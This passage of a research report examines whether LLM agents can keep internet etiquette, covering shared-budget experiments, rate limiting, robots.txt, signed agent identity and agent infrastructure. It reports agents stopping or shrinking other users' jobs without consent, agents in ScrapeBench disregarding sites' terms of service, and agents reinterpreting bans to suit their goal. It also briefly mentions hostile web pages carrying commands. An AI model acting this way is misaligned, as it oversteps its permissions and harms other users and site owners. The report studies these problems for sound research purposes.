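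Results from the harshest version explain some of this failure. The lake eventually yielded 28 units a round, enough for only four of the five agents. The group had to live off savings, remove a member or let somebody starve. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed when the preview showed who would be removed. Rehm then put different versions of one removal law to a vote. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview showed which agent would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effect.

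A shared fund worked better than voting on removals. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, nobody starved in 27.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 per cent without it. All five agents stayed in the group in ten of those eleven runs. Letting the models reason for longer produced the same success rate, but every successful group removed at least one member.

### Shared budgets, queues and rate limits

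In the experiments closest to the internet's own problems, agents working for different people share a limited computing resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) imagined four to sixteen researchers who each ask an agent to run jobs overnight. The jobs share one budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for text, and the budget is too small to run them all. The agents can message one another.

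Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved 12 per cent. A single agent that served all the researchers achieved 64 per cent with Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Sonnet 5. Without messages, the teams achieved 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

Larger teams' lower scores went along with inactive agents, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished, so greed doesn't seem to have been the main problem. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. An inactive agent leaves more for the others but doesn't help its own user.

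Agents built on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a test that scored only the group's output would usually have scored those runs higher.

Teams of agents did better when they were given clear priorities. In a related test, four agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline, using one or two shared testing machines. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, against 92 per cent for a single agent. When the researchers gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader that dropped the least important change, the teams reached 97 per cent. Opus 5 teams given the order did about as well without the leader.

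Agents that can't communicate may also collide because they reason alike. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 per cent. By comparison, if three agents each tried independently for a single place with a probability of one third, they would overload it about 26 per cent of the time.

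That benchmark requires more restraint than the agents' instructions did. The researchers told the agents to maximize their own scores, and an agent scored by going when there was room or by staying away when there wasn't. With three agents and one place, going succeeds if both others stay away, and staying away succeeds if both others go. If all three choose at random, the two choices are equally likely to succeed only when each agent goes half the time, which overloads the resource in half the rounds. The smaller models did about that badly, and the larger ones did worse. The runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

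*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a group leaves capacity unused even though all its agents received correct information that a service could handle more. Agents that receive the same information are equally likely to choose a given option, so too many of them can make the same choice.

Developers of LLM agents often leave backoff to the program around the model. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and an AI company's interface and applies TCP's rule of adding slowly and halving quickly. While replies come quickly, it raises the number of simultaneous requests it allows by half a request at a time, and it halves that number after an error such as a 429. An error at eight requests cuts the number to four, and the program then needs eight increases to get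 back. It also reads the Retry-After header and can pause the agents before they reach the limit.

The negotiation experiments in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) worked similarly. When an AI company refused a request, the researchers' code waited two seconds to two minutes before retrying, and the models had no part in that decision.

Few studies have tested whether a model would wait on its own initiative. *ToolSched* (2026) warns that agents sharing a computer may not know about one another and may keep retrying failed commands, which worsens the shortage, but it presents this as a reason to build a scheduler, not as a measured result. Chen and colleagues tested commercial fetchers but couldn't separate the model's choices from the code around it, so their results don't settle the question.

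### How realistic the tests are

Small changes to instructions can matter more than the resource or the institution. When Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal, adding one sentence could raise approval from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for concern for the group and 15 per cent when they asked for selfishness. These experiments therefore partly measure how well models carry out an operator's wishes. This is relevant to the internet because operators write the instructions there too, but laboratory prompts can't show what most operators will ask for.

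The games may also be too familiar. Models' training data includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and overfished lakes, and Gupta and colleagues hid their games' payoffs because they worry that an agent may repeat a remembered answer when the payoffs are stated openly. An agent could still recognize a fishing game and conserve the fish because that is the approved answer. A request to scrape a shop's landing page contains no similar hint, which may be one reason agents showed so little restraint in ScrapeBench, the only one of these tests to use real websites.

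Many of the common-pool experiments used small models to limit cost, and even the larger models in several studies are now well behind the best available. Stronger models may not show more restraint, since longer reasoning helped in some tests and made no difference in others.

The biggest difference from the internet is who runs the agents. Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model with similar instructions. Even in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, where each agent served a different person, one research team chose the models, wrote the instructions and supplied the tools. On a real website, a restrained agent may share the server with agents that other companies have told to take as much as they can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such agents would quickly take more of the resource than an agent told to respect it.

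## Which mechanisms carry over to LLM agents

Older internet programs kept to some voluntary rules for decades while working for self-interested owners, so LLM agents might do the same. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. A few suppliers can ship restraint as a default.
2. An operator gains little by breaking the rule.
3. Resource owners can identify violators cheaply.
4. They can refuse violators without hurting themselves.
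5. The rule says clearly whom it covers.

A self-interested operator has more reason to keep a rule if breaking it would gain little, if others can easily identify violators, and if they can easily refuse violators' requests. Restrained defaults matter because most operators will then never consider breaking the rule. If a rule's scope is unclear, an operator can deny having broken it.

Etiquette doesn't need all five to survive. Routers hardly ever identified or refused senders that ignored congestion, yet most senders slowed down, probably because their software did so by default and they had little to gain by changing it. Google's rules for bulk email relied instead on senders being easy to identify and refuse. An etiquette for agents could rely on either combination.

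### Who sets an agent's defaults

Linux's maintainers chose the default congestion control for much of the web, and a few AI companies can make similar choices for agents. When Anthropic changed how its fetcher handled "no-store" pages in October 2026, its customers didn't have to do anything. The software around a model can also restrain it. *HiveMind*, which paces groups of agents, starts with the known request limits of the AI company it connects to, so it can slow the agents down before a server refuses any requests.

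Whether suppliers will choose restraint is less certain. An aggressive default in Linux would have hurt the maintainers' own users, but an AI company's customers may get quicker and fuller answers when its agent ignores a website's requests, which harms the website instead. Chen and colleagues point out that a fetcher does not fully fit any of the older roles, so its supplier can decide which rules to follow. Defaults will therefore protect websites only if suppliers have some other reason to be considerate, such as the risk that sites will block them.

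### What an agent gains by breaking a rule

Obeying a crawl delay often slows an agent very little. Suppose it needs 200 pages and every site sets a ten-second delay between requests. If the pages are on 200 different sites, the agent can fetch them all at once without waiting. If they are on 20 sites, with ten pages on each, fetching from the sites in parallel takes about 90 seconds. If all 200 are on one site, it takes 33 minutes. Obeying a ban can be a much bigger disadvantage, because the agent may have no answer to give, while a competitor that ignores the ban does.

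Restraint can be a competitive disadvantage even when a rule concerns only speed. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) describes emulated tests in which a language model set a sender's speed. These senders shared capacity fairly with one another but lost out to conventional algorithms that sped up aggressively.

The advantage of using BBR, the aggressive algorithm, shrank in many settings as more senders adopted it. That may not happen when agents compete for something scarce, such as concert tickets. The fastest agent gets the ticket no matter how many others rush, so every operator has a reason to speed up.

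### Finding out who broke it

In 1994 a website owner could hope to know most crawlers by name, since Eichmann had counted only twenty-odd. Signed requests could make agents recognizable again. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an IETF working group adopted the signing scheme on 1 September 2026, but that Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing its agent's requests around 12 October, and that few of them carry a signature yet. As long as well-known agents send unsigned requests, a site can infer very little from a missing signature.

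Sites can't rely on IP addresses either. Chen and colleagues received requests from xAI's fetcher through more than a thousand networks. Of the 100 requests they checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked every data centre would still have let most of them in.

An agent that runs in its user's own browser is harder still to spot. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that a site may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, offers slightly more hope. It cites research showing that agents browse differently from people, but also that puzzles and similar challenges don't reliably stop them.

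### Refusing an agent and keeping the customer

Google loses almost nothing by refusing a bulk sender's mail, but few websites can do without the visitors Google sends. Chowdhury notes that Google supplies roughly 88 per cent of the visitors referred by other sites, and that it uses one crawler for both search and AI products. A site that wants those visitors has to let in a crawler that serves both.

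Personal agents may put more sites in this position. Sites have sometimes blocked intermediaries such as VPNs and asked people to visit directly. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a Cloudflare paper which argues that this approach will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. The paper gives no date for that.

How much a site loses by refusing an agent depends on its business. A publisher funded by advertising loses little by turning away an agent that doesn't view ads, but a shop may lose a sale. The shop can limit its losses by refusing only the user who caused the trouble. Cloudflare's customers can now do this with a scrambled ID for each user of a shared agent, but it works only if the agent's operator stops blocked users from opening new accounts.

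### Whether the rule covers agents

TCP's rule about slowing down applied to every TCP sender, but the scope of robots.txt is much less clear. The large AI companies disagree about whether it applies to fetchers that act on a user's request.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that society shouldn't simply extend crawler rules to agents that act with a user's permission. They think anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. In return, agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorized them. Platforms should say how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, using the mildest means that work. Server load and fraud would justify a restriction, but protecting a competitive position wouldn't. Lost advertising revenue might not either, since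 people may already use ad blockers.

A publisher could reply that it lets people read for free because most of them see the advertisements, so readers have no unconditional right to pass on to an agent. The proposal also leaves room for something like Koster's etiquette. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one question may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. A limit on requests would reduce that load without shutting the agent out.

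### How agents differ from older programs

Unlike a conventional crawler, an LLM agent can reinterpret a rule in light of its goal. An agent looking for the cheapest flight may conclude that an airline's ban on automated access is meant for companies that copy whole sites, not for an agent acting for one customer. In ScrapeBench, agents often disregarded a site's terms of service because robots.txt contained no ban.

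Sometimes the agent's reinterpretation will be right, as it would have been for the mistaken ban that Kahle found on the Library of Congress's website. But the agent's goal biases it towards one reading, and nobody from the website is there to argue for the other. The surrounding program can take the decision away from the model by pausing, but only for exact rules, such as a delay, and only if the agent can't reach the site another way, as it might if it can run its own commands.

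Agents also take instructions from their users, so, as Lee observes in *The age of agents*, bots' owners are no longer the only people directing them. Suppose an agent has 10 million users and 1 per cent tell it to ignore websites' rules. If it obeys, 100,000 people will override the supplier's default of following those rules. A supplier can prevent this by letting users choose the task but not how fast the agent sends requests.

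It is also harder to say who is to blame when several people give instructions. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that an action that passes through a chain of agents, platforms and tools may be traceable without anyone being accountable for it. (This is Rumman Chowdhury, not the Chowdhury who wrote *terms.txt*.) Loosemore recommends putting limits on important actions, whoever takes them. A service can cap spending, ask the customer to confirm, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the result. These measures still help if the service has mistaken an agent for a person.

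Operators can easily copy agents, and in the three-operator example one of them gained a larger share of the interface by doing so. Copying also weakens reputation, because an operator can replace a blocked agent with a copy that has a clean record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release have the same version label and the same digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so these details identify only a group. A reputation has to attach to something harder to copy, such as a company or a verified person.

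Identical agents may also make identical choices. Chopra, in *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, wants protocols to build in variety so that millions of agents don't all rush to the same option. If a server refuses 1,000 copies at once and tells each to wait ten seconds, copies that obey exactly will return together and may overload it again. Adding a random wait of up to a minute for each copy would spread their return to about 17 per second. Copying also has an advantage for etiquette, because a company that hosts its own agents can correct every copy, whereas Koster worried that authors couldn't correct robots already in circulation.

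Agents can read ordinary language, which could make some rules easier to keep. A site could include a note in its refusal that a full copy of its data is available for download, and an agent could switch to that copy without waiting for a programmer. *BeLLMan* (2025) similarly uses plain words to signal congestion inside an AI service, adding a request for a shorter answer to the model's prompt when the service is overloaded. Agents can also explain why they need a page or negotiate over who goes first. Being able to exchange messages helped the teams in Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget experiments.

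Because hostile pages can contain commands, developers try to make agents distrust instructions from websites. That distrust may lead an agent to ignore a polite request to slow down. A sensible exception would cover requests that only reduce what the agent does. Obeying a false one may leave the user waiting or without an answer, but it won't reveal a password.

### Agent infrastructure and identifiers

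The most detailed proposal for supporting norms from outside the model comes from Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and argue that roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. Their term "agent infrastructure" means shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents deal with everyone else. Several parts of it could support etiquette:

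- **Identity binding** links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them.
- **Certification** lets a third party vouch for some property of an agent, such as how much human review it gets.
- **Agent IDs** distinguish one running agent from another and can carry its certificates. If an agent divides a task among subagents, an ID can link their actions to the original.
- **Agent channels** separate agents' traffic from people's. A service could attract agents to the channel by offering higher limits there.
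- **Commitment devices** enforce agreements. Agents could promise not to overuse a resource as long as others also hold back, and lose a deposit if they broke the promise.

The idea of identifiers comes from earlier papers that Chan also worked on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed linking each action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggested giving each instance, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number.

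Identity binding doesn't have to make the user's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, still sees a privacy risk if different services can link an agent's activities to one person. For example, the services might learn that someone booking a flight has a medical condition and is traveling to a job interview without their employer's knowledge.

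Chowdhury's *terms.txt* design reduces this risk by giving each website a different pseudonym for the same user. Each site could then keep a record of that user's conduct, but sites couldn't match their records, so they also couldn't share a blocklist of users.

Chan and colleagues give examples of how such systems can go wrong. TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites, and one study found that sites with a seal were less trustworthy than sites without one. A poorly checked certificate for agents could likewise attract the operators that most need to look honest. Weak standards are also hard to replace. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it offline worldwide by announcing a false route. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version of the routing system that can verify such announcements.

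In the podcast episode *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a law professor, compares agent IDs to licence plates, which let the authorities trace a driver without revealing the driver's identity to every passer-by. He suggests capping the liability of companies that label their agents. The cap would give companies a reason to take part. Receivers had no such reason when engineers asked them to prove that they weren't hiding congestion.

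Zittrain also borrows from internet routing, where each packet carries a limit on how many routers may pass it on, so that a lost packet can't circulate forever. An agent could stop after a set number of steps until a person restarted it. But routers count the steps a packet takes, whereas an agent's operator would probably count its own agent's steps, so the limit would again depend on the operator's good faith.

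Other writers look to the institutions behind the internet. In CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, Mallik Tatipamula and Vinton Cerf, one of TCP's designers, call for an "IETF for AI", neutral registries for agent IDs, and an equivalent of TCP's congestion control. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether central platforms should assign the IDs. A standards body could give suppliers a common rule to build in, but the IETF's experience with BBR suggests it couldn't make them do so.

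### New files with an old weakness

Critics doubt that more files like robots.txt will help. Chowdhury describes llms.txt, ai.txt and several similar files as "declarations with nothing behind them".

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt to answer this objection, and describes it as "not an honor system". An agent states its purpose with each request, and the server applies the policy for that purpose. In the paper's example, a personal agent may read 100,000 tokens of text a day without logging in, while a training crawler needs a licence. But as with *terms.txt*, the server can't verify the stated purpose, so a training crawler can claim to be a personal agent. Signatures don't solve this because, as Reyzelman (2026) points out in *Intent, Not Identity*, a site that knows who is making a request still doesn't know whether to allow it.

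A robots.txt file can guide operators who are willing to follow it, although critics are right that it can't restrain the others. In the San Diego tests, most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed the file. Publishing it also took little effort, and nobody had to identify or punish the crawlers that complied.

### Eight mechanisms compared

In the last column, "evidence" means researchers, companies or courts have observed something relevant about AI crawlers, fetchers or agents. "Analogy" means the verdict relies on an older case, such as email or search engines.

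| Mechanism | Condition it needs | Does the condition hold now? | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Suppliers control the software and want restraint | They have control, but not always the motive | Carries over for speed limits, less well for bans | Evidence that suppliers set different defaults; analogy for whether users will keep them |
| Reciprocity | Both sides benefit and either can leave | Sometimes, where agents bring sales or readers; seldom for training | Carries over best to shops and search | Evidence on visitors sent; analogy with search engines for compliance |
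| Reputation | A record attaches to an identity that is costly to replace | For large companies, but not for single agents | Carries over for companies | Evidence from laboratory games; analogy for the web |
| Signed identity | Most honest agents sign their requests | Not yet | Supports other mechanisms but restrains nobody alone | Evidence on adoption; analogy with email for its effects |
| Blocklists | Sites can identify violators and afford to refuse them | Often for declared crawlers, rarely for agents in users' browsers | Carries over in part | Analogy with email |
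| Isolation | Nobody can cheaply multiply the unit that gets a share | For interfaces with verified accounts, but not for open pages | Best protection against overload; no help against copying | Evidence that interfaces can limit agents; analogy with networks for fair shares |
| Prices | The owner wants to sell and can make users pay | For some tools and data, rarely for ordinary pages | Promising for interfaces, unproven for pages | Evidence from a small market |
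| Law | A clear duty and a defendant worth suing | Depends on the country and the rule | In the US, supports barriers and contracts more than robots.txt | Evidence from court rulings; analogy for deterrence |
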